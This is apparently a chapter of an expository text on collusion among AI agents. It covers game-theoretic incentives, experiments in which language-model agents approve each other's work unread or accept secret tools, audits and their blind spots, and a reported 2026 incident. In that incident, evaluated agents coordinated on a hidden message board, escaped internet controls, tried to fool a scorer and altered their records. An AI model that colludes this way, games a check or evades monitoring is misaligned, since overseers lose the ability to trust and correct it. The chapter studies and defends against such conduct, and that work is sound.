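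A random signal can also reduce the payoff lost to false alarms when actions are hidden. In the weekly-release example with δ at 0.9, two agents that punish every failure with permanent defection average 2.05 a round. If they instead look up the same random number after each failure and start the punishment only 28% of the time, the threat is still just strong enough to deter them from skipping tests. Their average payoff rises to 2.6, the highest possible when both agents are punished equally.

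The number must be public, like any signal that starts a punishment. The agents must also be unable to predict it, or they would skip their tests in weeks when a failure would go unpunished. The repeating sequence that helped the fishing agents take turns would fail here because it is predictable.

### Mediators, contracts and changing partners

Agents can use a contract to change the payoffs. In the running example, suppose both agree that an agent that defects on a cooperator will pay the cooperator slightly more than 2. Defecting on a cooperator then earns less than 3, and cooperating with a defector earns more than 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is now best whatever the other agent does, even in a single round between impatient agents. If the payment grows with the stake, this also holds when the stake is large.

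A mediator chooses moves for agents that delegate their decisions to it. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. Two agents that delegate get 3 each, while an agent that refuses gets at most 1 if its partner delegates. The agents do not have to monitor each other, but they must trust the mediator to follow its plan.

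*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements with repetition and reputation. Six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, played four dilemmas in every possible combination. They played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return. They also played the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other, so both end up with low prices.

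In the repetition setting, the same two players stayed together, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and could see the last three rounds. In the reputation setting, players changed partners at random every round and could see the new partner's recent record. One version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. In the mediator and contract settings, the models wrote proposals and voted on them before playing.

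The table gives average payoffs, where 0 is what everyone gets by defecting and 1 is what everyone gets by cooperating. In the last column, the researchers repeatedly increased the share of models that earned more and reduced the share of those that earned less:

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
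| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Cooperation was much weaker when partners kept changing, even though players could see each other's records. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, so a good reputation did not help. This differs from the theory, in which reputation can support cooperation as well as repetition can when players see the fuller records. Showing more history seemed to make the results worse, though the difference between the two versions is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Keeping the same agents together, where possible, is probably a better first step than building a reputation system.

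The low score with no arrangement partly reflects the prompt, which told each model to maximise its own points. That instruction makes the other results more useful, because they do not depend on the models being altruistic. Most models justified their choices by self-interest, and models spread when they scored higher.

Contracts scored highest at first, partly because GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate to a mediator when they should have. Contracts lost this advantage as these models became less common. They also divided the gains unevenly. With all models equally common, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 and GPT-4o only 0.45. Writing a good contract was hardest in the trust game, where the two players have different roles and most models' proposals made cooperation a stable choice only 50% to 67% of the time.

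### Contracts when rewards are random

In that experiment, payoffs were fixed and payments depended on actions that everyone could see. With random payoffs, a contract's design depends on what its enforcer can observe.

If there is a reliable record of actions, payoff noise does not affect incentives. An agent that skips its tests owes a penalty of slightly more than 2, regardless of how the release turns out. An agent that tests carefully but has bad luck owes no penalty and receives no compensation, so agents still bear the risk in their own payoffs.

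If the enforcer can see only rewards, the agents can pool them and split the total equally. In the running example, each then gets an average of 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if one does and 1 if neither does. Cooperating is again best whatever the other agent does, even though nobody has observed an action. Pooling also reduces the typical swing in each agent's reward by about 30% if the two rewards vary independently and by the same amount, but it gives no protection against a shock that hits both.

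Pooling requires an honest account of both agents' rewards and costs. If the agents share revenue but each pays for its own computing time, an agent bears the full cost of testing and gets only half the benefit. It may then be better off skipping the tests.

The hardest case is the weekly release, where the enforcer knows only that the product failed. Payments between the agents cannot deter both of them, because any rule that makes one agent pay the other after a failure rewards the other for causing it, so the money has to go to someone else. As with punishment, each agent must lose 4 after every failure, which lowers its average payoff by 0.4 a round, to 2.6, even when both test.

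Mutual defection destroys value, but a fine transfers it to the third party. The third party could pay each agent a fixed 0.4 every round, which would restore the average payoff to 3. Each agent's payoff would still depend on luck, with a gain of 0.4 in a good week and a loss of 3.6 in a bad one. Since the third party keeps the fines, it should not decide whether a release has failed.

With better evidence, the agents can pay penalties to each other, so the pair loses no money. Suppose a failure report shows whose half was faulty, and skipping tests raises the chance of a fault in an agent's own half from 5% to 55%. The agent whose half was faulty can then pay its partner 4. When both agents test, these payments cancel out over time and each agent earns 3 on average.

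In each case, the payment must be at least the gain from defecting divided by how much defecting raises the chance of having to pay. If skipping tests raised that chance by only 5 percentage points, the payment would have to be 40. Careful agents would occasionally owe this through bad luck, and some could not afford it. It may therefore be cheaper to improve the records than to write harsher contracts.

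### Matching measures to noise

In the table, "inferred" means that the measure follows from a calculation or from an experiment without that kind of noise:

| Kind of noise | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Changing stakes | Check larger rounds more often | Inferred |
| Changing stakes | Use a mediator, or contract payments that grow with the stake | Inferred; Tewolde and colleagues tested mediators and contracts with fixed payoffs |
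| Payoff noise | Check actions at random instead of judging by rewards | Inferred |
| Payoff noise | Pool rewards by contract | Inferred |
| Hidden actions | Check less often after a run of cooperation | Tested in simulations by Perret and colleagues; the one-in-nine rate is inferred |
| Hidden actions | Take turns according to a repeating signal | Tested in a simulated fishery by Danassis and colleagues |
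| Hidden actions | Use a shared random number to decide which failures to punish | Inferred |
| Hidden actions | Make contract payments depend on results | Inferred |
| Action errors | Check less often after a run of cooperation | Tested in simulations by Perret and colleagues |
| Action errors | Talk before the first round and again later | Tested between people; inferred for AI agents, since GPT-5.2 played without errors |

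## Recognising collusion among AI agents

Contracts, shared signals and records of past behaviour can keep agents cooperating, whatever they are cooperating on. They would sustain cooperation equally well between two agents that have fallen into the habit of approving each other's work without reading it. Whether that habit counts as collusion depends on the definition, and people who study AI agents use at least three.

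### Three meanings of the word

The broadest definitions of collusion include any cooperation that somebody dislikes. Hammond and colleagues' definition, unwanted cooperation between AI systems, is one example. Such a definition covers every harmful case, but whether something counts as collusion then depends on whose wishes matter. If two agents share information to catch a fraudulent seller, the seller will dislike it, but few people would call it collusion. Considering only third parties whose interests the agents were meant to serve or respect excludes the seller, but someone must still decide what the agents owed to whom.

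A narrower definition, closer to the dictionary's, requires a secret agreement. Brown relied on this definition when objecting to the use of "collusion" for trading programs that had agreed on nothing. Secrecy gives investigators something definite to look for, and agents would have good reason to hide if their overseers could easily stop them. But this definition excludes agents that do harm openly and go unnoticed because nobody reads their logs.

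To recognise collusion, economists check whether a threat of punishment sustains the agents' cooperation. A researcher can test this by making one agent break the pattern and watching how the others respond, as Ye did with Q-learners. Under this test, the "naive collusion" of identical bandit learners does not count as collusion, because it does not rely on threats.

Suppose the two reviewers approve each other's work unread and record this in a log anyone can read. Their overseer wanted real reviews, so this is collusion in the first sense. It is not collusion in the second, because they don't hide it. It is collusion in the third sense, the economists', if one agent would respond with harsher reviews when the other started checking properly, but not if each approves only because approving is easier.

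### A checking rule that agents could not follow

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied two such reviewers in a game that Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) described in *PROVE* and reran with Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model. Two agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, such as analysing code, then they exchange messages and accept or reject each other's work. The agents remember earlier episodes, and at the end of each episode, each writes itself a private note for later use.

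The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received its partner's complete work log. A log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but an agent can send only five messages of 200 characters each. An agent never receives the complete log, so it has to reject every time if it follows the rule.

The reward favours accepting the partner's work. A verdict earns 10 points if it is right, and about 87% of the work is correct. Accepting work without reading it therefore earns 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it without reading earns 1.3. After most rejections, the agent also receives a message that its verdict was wrong.

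Shi and colleagues count an episode as collusive if both agents accept. Across ten models, 93.6% of trajectories, or complete ten-episode games, contained at least one collusive episode. This figure does not show how often agents colluded within a game, which varied widely between models. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues rescored, both agents accepted in 14% of episodes for Gemma 4 31B, 49% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 82% for Claude Opus 4.6.

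Collusion begins either when the agents agree in their messages to accept without full logs or when one of them privately relaxes the rule. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) ran a version of the game with fewer messages on three models, one of which Shi and colleagues had also tested, and analysed 45 pairs of agents that had begun to collude. An automated judge found an explicit agreement in only nine of them.

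The agents' notes show how private relaxation works. Of 100 Qwen agents in Shi and colleagues' data, 98 wrote a note loosening the rule before they first accepted without the log. When an agent had been rejecting, it accepted in the next episode 64% of the time after such a note, compared with 11% after other notes.

### Collusion or rule-bending?

Each agent has a reason to accept its partner's work whether or not the partner accepts in return, because the points for a verdict depend on whether that work is correct. The game therefore lacks the central feature of a prisoner's dilemma, a private gain from letting the other agent down, so the agents don't need threats to keep accepting.

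One of Luo and colleagues' experiments supports this reading. They paired an ordinary Qwen agent with one they had trained to insist on the log. The ordinary agent accepted without the log in 69% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when paired with another ordinary agent. That difference could easily be due to chance. An agent that was trading approvals should have stopped giving them when its partner gave so few in return.

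Frequent joint acceptance also doesn't prove that the agents are coordinating. If each agent independently accepted 72.5% of the time, both would accept in about 53% of episodes. Both actually accepted in 65%, but some excess would occur even if neither influenced the other, because they receive the same kind of feedback and learn the same lesson at about the same time.

The impossible rule also makes the agents' behaviour easier to excuse. Cahyono calls accepting a summary "a reasonable adaptation to a rule that cannot be followed". None of the 45 pairs that never received a reward colluded in ten episodes, so the agents colluded only when a reward conflicted with the rule.

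The rule cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also broke it when they could have followed it. When Luo and colleagues let agents send complete logs, ordinary agents still accepted without a complete log in 47.5% of verdicts. That figure counts a log with altered formatting as missing. Comparing only letters and digits lowers it to 35%.

The approvals were also worthless to an overseer. With the message limit in place, ordinary agents accepted faulty work in 10.5% of all verdicts. About 14% of the work they accepted was faulty, compared with about 13% of all the work, so an approval was no evidence that the work was better than average. Agents that followed the rule would have been no more informative, because they would have rejected everything.

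The game is thus good evidence that language-model agents will drop a checking rule when the feedback penalises them for following it, but much weaker evidence that they will coordinate against an overseer. A version in which agents could follow the rule but would score lower for doing so would test coordination better, especially if the reward for accepting depended on the partner accepting too.

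### Auditing what agents say and what they do

When agents share a goal with a measurable score, an auditor can look for harm to that goal instead of a broken rule. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of language-model agents that schedule meetings, divide up software jobs or arrange hospital transfers. It defines collusion as a subgroup coordinating to steer the team towards outcomes that conflict with the team's assigned goal.

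Their audit has two parts. The first starts from each agent's regret, which is the best reward it could have earned, given what the others did, minus the reward it actually earned. The auditors then calculate

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the suspected group.

If two suspected agents have an average regret of 0.1 and the rest of the team averages 0.3, the coalition advantage is 0.2. In the second part, a language model reads the agents' messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

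To see whether ordinary agents would collude unprompted, Nakamura and colleagues gave two members of a team a private channel, with no instruction to misuse it. In another version, they also told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. They tested 19 models and compared each version with a team that had only a public channel:

| | Coalition advantage rose | Message rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
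| Private channel only | 11 of 19 models | 2 of 19 models |
| Private channel and instruction | 15 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a secret channel. The count in the first row weakly supports this. If the channel had no effect, each model would still have about an even chance of showing some increase, so 11 or more of the 19 would show one about a third of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time.

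An increase would not necessarily mean collusion either. A private channel gives two agents more opportunity to plan as well as a way to hide what they say, and Nakamura and colleagues say they cannot fully separate these effects. In one message they quote from the version without the instruction, an agent tells its partner which job it is taking and suggests they avoid duplicating work, which sounds like ordinary teamwork.

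The two parts of the audit often give different results. Some agents planned in their messages to favour each other but then mostly chose ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage without writing anything suspicious. Across models, the correlation between the two measures was only −0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it. An overseer who relied on messages alone would therefore accuse some agents that did no harm and miss others that did.

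Watching the team's total score can also fail to reveal collusion. In the hospital task, some coalitions had instructions to favour themselves without changing that score. When the coalition included the agent that controlled shared resources, the total score stayed close to an honest team's, but the coalition usually benefited.

The audit works because the tasks last a single step and have known scores, so the auditors can calculate what any other choice would have earned. Because it relies on single-step tasks, it cannot detect punishments spread over many rounds. The auditors also have to know whom to suspect. A team of ten contains 45 pairs, so testing every pair at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about two false alarms on average, even if the whole team were honest.

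### Offering agents a secret advantage

An agent may also have to decide whether to acquire the means to collude. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models secret tools for colluding in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players bluff about their cards and challenge one another's claims. In Cleanup, they collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans the river.

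The offer was either a private channel to one other player or private strategy hints for the pair. It described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Agents could refuse without penalty, and the tool became active only if the chosen partner also agreed.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Zeng and Rudzicz then reworded the offer, keeping the tool private and exclusive but removing the statement that it was unfair. The two models that had always refused now often accepted:

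| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, described as unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |

Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted neutrally worded offers. Models that refuse may therefore be reacting more to the word "unfair" than to the tool, and someone recruiting an agent into a scheme would probably not use that word.

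Accepting a neutral offer is harder to condemn, since honest teams routinely use private channels. Zeng and Rudzicz count refusal as the right answer in every case, which assumes that the agent should recognise the unfairness on its own. They do show that the two models were not accepting everything, since under the same neutral wording the models accepted harmless analysis and guidance tools at most 37% of the time.

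The setting probably matters too. In a game about bluffing, a secret tool may look like another legitimate move. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted the channel. All eight open models behaved as before. Results from games with different goals, or from real work, could differ greatly.

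Four small open models also played the games with the tools active. In Liar's Bar, agents challenged other players' claims 31% of the time with a private channel and 98% of the time without one. Their average score was 31.8 points a game with the channel and 10.3 without it. About 74% of their private messages included a pact not to challenge each other. These pacts are closer to the economists' definition of collusion than the agents' behaviour in the reviewing game, because each partner gives up something in return for protection. Making one partner break the pact would show whether the partners kept it because they feared losing this protection.

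### How many rounds detection takes

Researchers who run such experiments can read every message and often know which agents to watch. But an overseer may have only the results of the agents' work, and when payoffs are random, a run of bad results may be due to chance.

Suppose the overseer's results vary with a standard deviation of 2 a round and collusion would lower their average by 0.5. The overseer knows the honest average and wants a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting real collusion. The number of independent rounds needed is

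n = [(1.645 + 1.282) × 2/0.5]² ≈ 137.

The first number in the brackets sets the false-alarm rate and the second sets the detection rate. After 137 rounds, the overseer has already lost about 69 points to the collusion. Halving the shift to 0.25 or doubling the standard deviation to 4 would increase the number of rounds needed to about 548. If the overseer has to estimate the honest average from earlier results, it needs data from about 274 rounds before the suspected change and another 274 after it.

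In a repeated game, rounds are rarely independent. A punishment can lower several results in a row, and busy seasons can raise them together. Let ρ be the correlation between one result and the next, and suppose it fades steadily over longer gaps. The required number of rounds is then multiplied by roughly (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ):

| Correlation between successive rounds | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 74 |
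| 0 | 137 |
| 0.2 | 206 |
| 0.5 | 411 |
| 0.8 | 1,233 |

Taking turns can cause negative correlation, because a good result tends to follow a bad one. Positive correlation is more dangerous to ignore. An overseer who ignored a positive correlation of 0.5 and stopped after 137 rounds would raise false alarms 17% of the time instead of 5%, and would detect only 77% of real cases.

Results from the same pair also tend to be similar, so Cahyono estimated uncertainty by resampling complete histories rather than single episodes. If any two results from the same pair have a correlation of 0.3 and each pair plays ten rounds, testing a model would take about 507 rounds from 51 pairs. Having each pair play more rounds would reduce the number of pairs only a little, because the test would still need about 41 however many rounds each played.

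If two of 100 monitored pairs are colluding, the 5% test will flag about five honest pairs and miss one of the colluding pairs about a fifth of the time, so most of the flagged pairs will be innocent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% largely solves this problem but raises the number of independent rounds needed from 137 to about 306.

A lower average does not prove collusion, because honest agents may have become worse at their work. The economists' test is more specific and can be much faster. The overseer makes one agent break the suspected pattern for one round, then return to it and record its payoff in the next. In the running example, if the partner retaliates, that payoff averages 0 instead of 3. With a standard deviation of 2, about four trials give the same error rates as 137 rounds of watching. But the method would find nothing in Shi and colleagues' game, because those agents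 kept accepting without any threat of retaliation.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of unsanctioned coordination between AI agents occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models, running with reduced safeguards, communicated through unauthorised channels, escaped controls on their internet access and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

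METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway. As in the reviewing game, the agents could not earn the reward by following the rules.

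The agents quickly divided up the work. METR estimates that one of them sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

This was collusion in the broadest sense, since OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. The secrecy test is harder to apply. METR found that agents looked for ways to alter their own records because they believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. They were hiding evidence from an automated check, which differs from hiding a plan from people.

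The economists' definition fits less well. A general method for misleading the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, so most had a reason to contribute without any threat of punishment. This resembles a stag hunt more than a prisoner's dilemma. That incentive does not explain why some agents put their own results at risk. OpenAI's training may be part of the reason. According to Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, OpenAI thinks that training agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks, made them more willing to defer to other agents.

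Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that tests of single agents cannot establish that a group is safe. In reasoning records that OpenAI published, agents justified continuing the attack on the grounds that their peers were already doing it. Anderson also notes that this influence is hard to measure. Agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that joined may have been easier to persuade than the rest.

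Anderson compares the incident with two others. In the first, the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs. In the second, a hacking group divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking parts and gave them to different Claude agents. The hackers planned how the parts would combine to do harm, and no agent needed to know about it. Harm caused by a group of agents therefore doesn't by itself show that they colluded.

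Agents can also act together without communicating, because copies of a model tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of a shared project. In a pricing game with three to eight agents, those with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those with no direct channel still matched one another's public prices to the penny. An overseer who searched only for secret messages would miss the second group. Similarity can also destroy cooperation. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

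Communication between agents is not suspicious in itself. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls it "not inherently problematic" but a potential source of risk. Agents that share a large job have to divide it up and pass on what they learn, as the agents on the message board did.

The incident shows that agents can organise themselves on a large scale against their overseer's wishes, but it was not a repeated-game experiment. Nobody set the payoffs, fixed the partners, varied the chance of another round or ran a comparison group without the message board. It therefore cannot show how patient agents must be to sustain collusion, or how often such coordination would arise under normal safeguards. METR's data also missed a small part of the activity, and its investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very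 long transcripts.

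## Preventing collusion and ending it once formed

An overseer who cannot watch every agent could reward agents for reporting one another. Proponents argue that AI systems whose aims differ from their overseer's will usually have different aims from each other too, so they have no loyalty to one another. One member can also expose the whole group. If each agent had an independent 5% chance of reporting the others, the chance of at least one report would be 40% with ten agents and 92% with fifty. Designers can make reporting more likely by using different models, limiting messages between agents, and giving each agent separate jobs with no shared history.

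Pessimists reply that two agents with different aims can still both gain by keeping quiet and dividing the proceeds, and that capable agents would see this. If agents reason alike, their chances of reporting are also correlated. When one copy of a model decides to stay silent, the other copies probably do too.

Future agents might also verify each other's promises. *Proof of Collusion*, an essay whose author concedes that its arguments aren't watertight, starts from a result in game theory. Programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate even in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, because each can prove that the other will. Cryptography might let AI systems exchange such proofs without revealing anything else about themselves. One objection is that an agent could display a cooperative program and then run a different one, so the proof would also have to cover the hardware. Another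 is that proving things about neural networks is extremely hard, and that anyone who could do it would also find AI safety much easier.

### What a reporting reward changes

Suppose the two agents in the running example cover for each other, and "defecting" now means reporting the partner. The overseer pays a reward, B, for a correct report. An agent that reports a silent partner gets 5 + B in that round and 1 in every later round, so both stay silent if

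3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + B + δ/(1 − δ), which gives B ≤ (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ).

In a single round, the agents would report each other without any reward, because reporting a silent partner yields 5, while mutual silence yields 3. A reward matters more when reporting would otherwise leave the agent worse off. If reporting a silent partner yielded only 2, for example, any reward above 1 would tempt the agent to report.

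Repetition can undo this, because the overseer pays the reward once while a pair that stays silent keeps earning. The reward must exceed 16 to break the agents' silence when δ is 0.9, and 196 when δ is 0.99.

A smaller reward can still make the agents distrust each other. Suppose an agent that reports its partner earns 10, the partner is fined 10, and two simultaneous reports cancel out. With δ at 0.9, mutual silence is still an equilibrium, but an agent needs to be about 65% sure its partner will stay silent before it does the same, compared with 6% without the reward and fine. Rewards are therefore most useful early, before a long record of silence has made each agent confident in the other. Agents that could verify each other's commitments would have that confidence from the start.

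Some agents may tell the truth without a reward. In a side experiment, Cahyono had an auditor ask colluding GPT-6-Luna agents whether they had received their partner's complete work log. The partner lost 10 points if the agent truthfully answered "no." None of the 60 answers was false, although the same agents had just accepted their partners' work in 50 of 60 verdicts. The evidence is modest, because lying would not have directly benefited the agents and the agents came from only ten pairs. If a quarter of all such pairs would lie, a sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time.

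### Ending collusion that has already formed

Cahyono's main experiment used the reviewing game in which agents must see a complete log before accepting work but cannot send one. It began with 45 pairs, 15 for each of three models, in which both agents had already accepted each other's work twice. Cahyono saved each pair's history and resumed it several times with one thing changed, for a total of 1,325 runs. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next four or five episodes:

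| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty of 10 points with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, rewards continue | 33% | 79% | 49% |
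| Both agents replaced, rewards continue | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents needed a reward to start colluding, but most continued without it. Under the penalty, accepting a partner's work without the log earned 10p − 10 on average, where p is the probability that the work is correct, while rejecting it earned 10(1 − p). Rejecting was better whenever the work had any chance of being faulty, yet most pairs kept accepting. They had only four episodes to react, and an unexplained low score can look like bad luck. An audit message that named the violation worked much better on GPT-6-Luna, where collusion fell in all 15 histories, but it had only a small effect on the other two models.

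Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory, so a fresh copy took over under the same name. With rewards stopped, the newcomer never accepted work without the log, so the pair never colluded. But the remaining agent still did so in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models. Its memory held a few episodes in which accepting a summary had usually been rewarded, and that lesson did not depend on who the partner was. Telling the remaining GPT-6-Luna agents about the replacement made no difference. Cahyono contrasts this with earlier work in which Q-learners stopped colluding when they met a new rival, because each had fitted its strategy to the rival it trained with.

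While rewards continued, the newcomer also learned to accept. Pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents that included a colluder were colluding again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. The colluder did not have to persuade the newcomer, because their separate acceptance rates were enough to explain how often both accepted. The colluder accepted 75% of the time and the newcomer 40%, so independent choices would produce joint acceptance in 30% of episodes, close to the 33% observed. Two fresh agents each accepted 31% of the time, which would produce joint acceptance in about 10% of episodes, and the observed rate was 12%. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

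Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every pair once rewards had stopped, but a complete wipe also erases anything useful the agents have learned about their work and each other. Removing only the past messages, the private notes or the reasons given for verdicts was much less reliable. Across the three models, collusion continued in eight of nine cases, and the exception was GPT-6-Luna without its past messages. In a small follow-up with five of that model's pairs, agents that remembered only their last five episodes colluded 24% of the time at first and stopped once the rewarded episodes had dropped out of memory.

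Cahyono then repaired the channel so that complete logs could get through, and planted faults in one agent's work. The other agent accepted the faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases for the three models, about the same as agents with no memory of colluding. The repair ended the collusion immediately, and nobody had to catch the agents first. This may be harder outside an experiment, because the cause of this collusion was built into the game, while elsewhere it can be difficult to identify.

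The experiment, reported in a preprint, tested three small or fast models in one game and included only pairs that began colluding within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer to start colluding might stop more easily. When Cahyono tested five GPT-6-Luna pairs on database searches instead of code, telling the agents that rewards had stopped reduced collusion to 1 of 25 episodes. The agents also had no threats with which to enforce collusion, so the results concern a shared habit more than the cartels of economic theory.

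### Training agents to follow the rule

An overseer who controls training can change the agents themselves. The obvious method is to reward correct verdicts and add a penalty for accepting faulty work, but Luo and colleagues show that this gets harder as the agents improve. Suppose a wrong rejection costs 1 point and accepting faulty work costs 1 + λ, while a correct verdict earns 1. Without the log, accepting still pays better if

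λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p),

where p is again the chance that the partner's work is correct. At 87% the penalty must be above 11, and at 99% above 196. (By coincidence, the formula is the same as the one for the reporting reward.) Such large penalties for rare events also make training unstable.

The PROVE method bases the reward on evidence. An agent that accepts work without the log loses a point, and one that rejects it without the log loses nothing, whatever the quality of the work. With the log, a correct verdict earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. The method also gives separate credit to the agent's messages and notes, and to its work on its own task. After fewer than 200 training games of six episodes each, collusion between Qwen3.6-27B agents in ten-episode games fell from 65% to 1%, with no detectable change in how well they did their own tasks.

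When the agents could send complete logs, the share of verdicts that accepted work on the basis of a complete log rose from 40.5% to 50.5%, so the training did not simply teach them to reject everything. The agents still sometimes wrote notes suggesting they relax the rule, but they followed such a note in the next verdict only 9% of the time, down from 72%. The method needs a reliable automatic check that the evidence has arrived, which is easier to build for a log than for a price.

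### Fines and audits

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) propose AI versions of the main measures that human institutions use against collusion, including fines, leniency for those who confess, audits and changes to the market.

A fine makes collusion less profitable. Suppose each round of collusion carries a probability a of a fine F for both agents, and an agent that breaks away avoids it. Collusion then pays 3 − aF a round, and it fails if aF is greater than 4δ − 2. Regularly changing partners works differently, because an agent that may never meet its partner again has less to fear from punishment. If partners separate with probability r after each round and their new partners know nothing of the past, collusion fails when δ(1 − r) is below 0.5. The amounts needed to break collusion are:

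| δ | One-off reporting reward | Expected fine per round | Chance of a new partner each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 16 | 1.6 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 196 | 1.96 | 49% |

An expected fine of 2 a round is enough to deter collusion however patient the agents are, because they face it in every round they collude. The fine has to come quickly, though. If the overseer needs 137 rounds of results to detect collusion, as in the earlier calculation, an agent with a δ of 0.9 discounts a fine at the end to almost nothing, and an agent with a δ of 0.99 discounts it to a quarter of its value. Frequent random audits with moderate fines therefore deter impatient agents better than a slow investigation with a very large fine.

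Learning agents respond to fines that reach them in a form they can use. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and co-authors in which Q-learners lost reward whenever they priced above the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. A Q-learner puts the penalty directly into its estimates, but a language model has to work out from its transcript why its score fell. This may be why Cahyono's unexplained penalty had so little effect.

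Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared a warning in the prompt with a charge for expected damages. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 periods, using a prompt that stressed protecting profits. Without intervention, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of 21 runs. The warning lowered prices but did not eliminate overpricing. The charge brought prices close to the competitive level. Garra based it on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which damages grow with the overcharge. In that model, a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, because the fine is the same for a small overcharge as for a large one.

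Fines also punish innocent agents. If audits catch 10% of colluding rounds and wrongly flag 1% of honest ones, the fine must exceed 22 to make collusion worse than competing. Honest agents then lose 0.22 a round on average, over a fifth of their competitive payoff of 1. Agents might stop helping each other so that they aren't flagged. Idowu and colleagues add that an owner can escape a ban by releasing a slightly altered agent under a new name.

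Some proposed audits measure regret, which is how much more a seller could have earned with different prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) shows that comparing a seller's results with the best single price is too weak a test, because two sellers can both pass it while keeping prices high. It instead proposes calibrated regret, where the auditor checks, for each price a seller charged, whether another price would have earned more in those same rounds. Two sellers cannot both pass this test while charging more than the competitive price, and if one seller manipulates the other, the manipulator fails.

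However, regret does not distinguish collusion from wanted cooperation. In the running example, an agent that always cooperates with a cooperator could have earned 5 instead of 3 in every round, so it has a regret of 2. The test would flag a cartel, but also two software agents that reliably test each other's code. An overseer can therefore use it only where the agents are supposed to compete.

### Leniency for agents that report

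Leniency programs fine the members of a cartel but spare the first to confess. In 2016 the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers 2.93 billion euros, but MAN, the first to confess, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion. For an AI agent, immunity works like the reporting reward, so it also loses its effect when the agents expect to keep profiting together for a long time.

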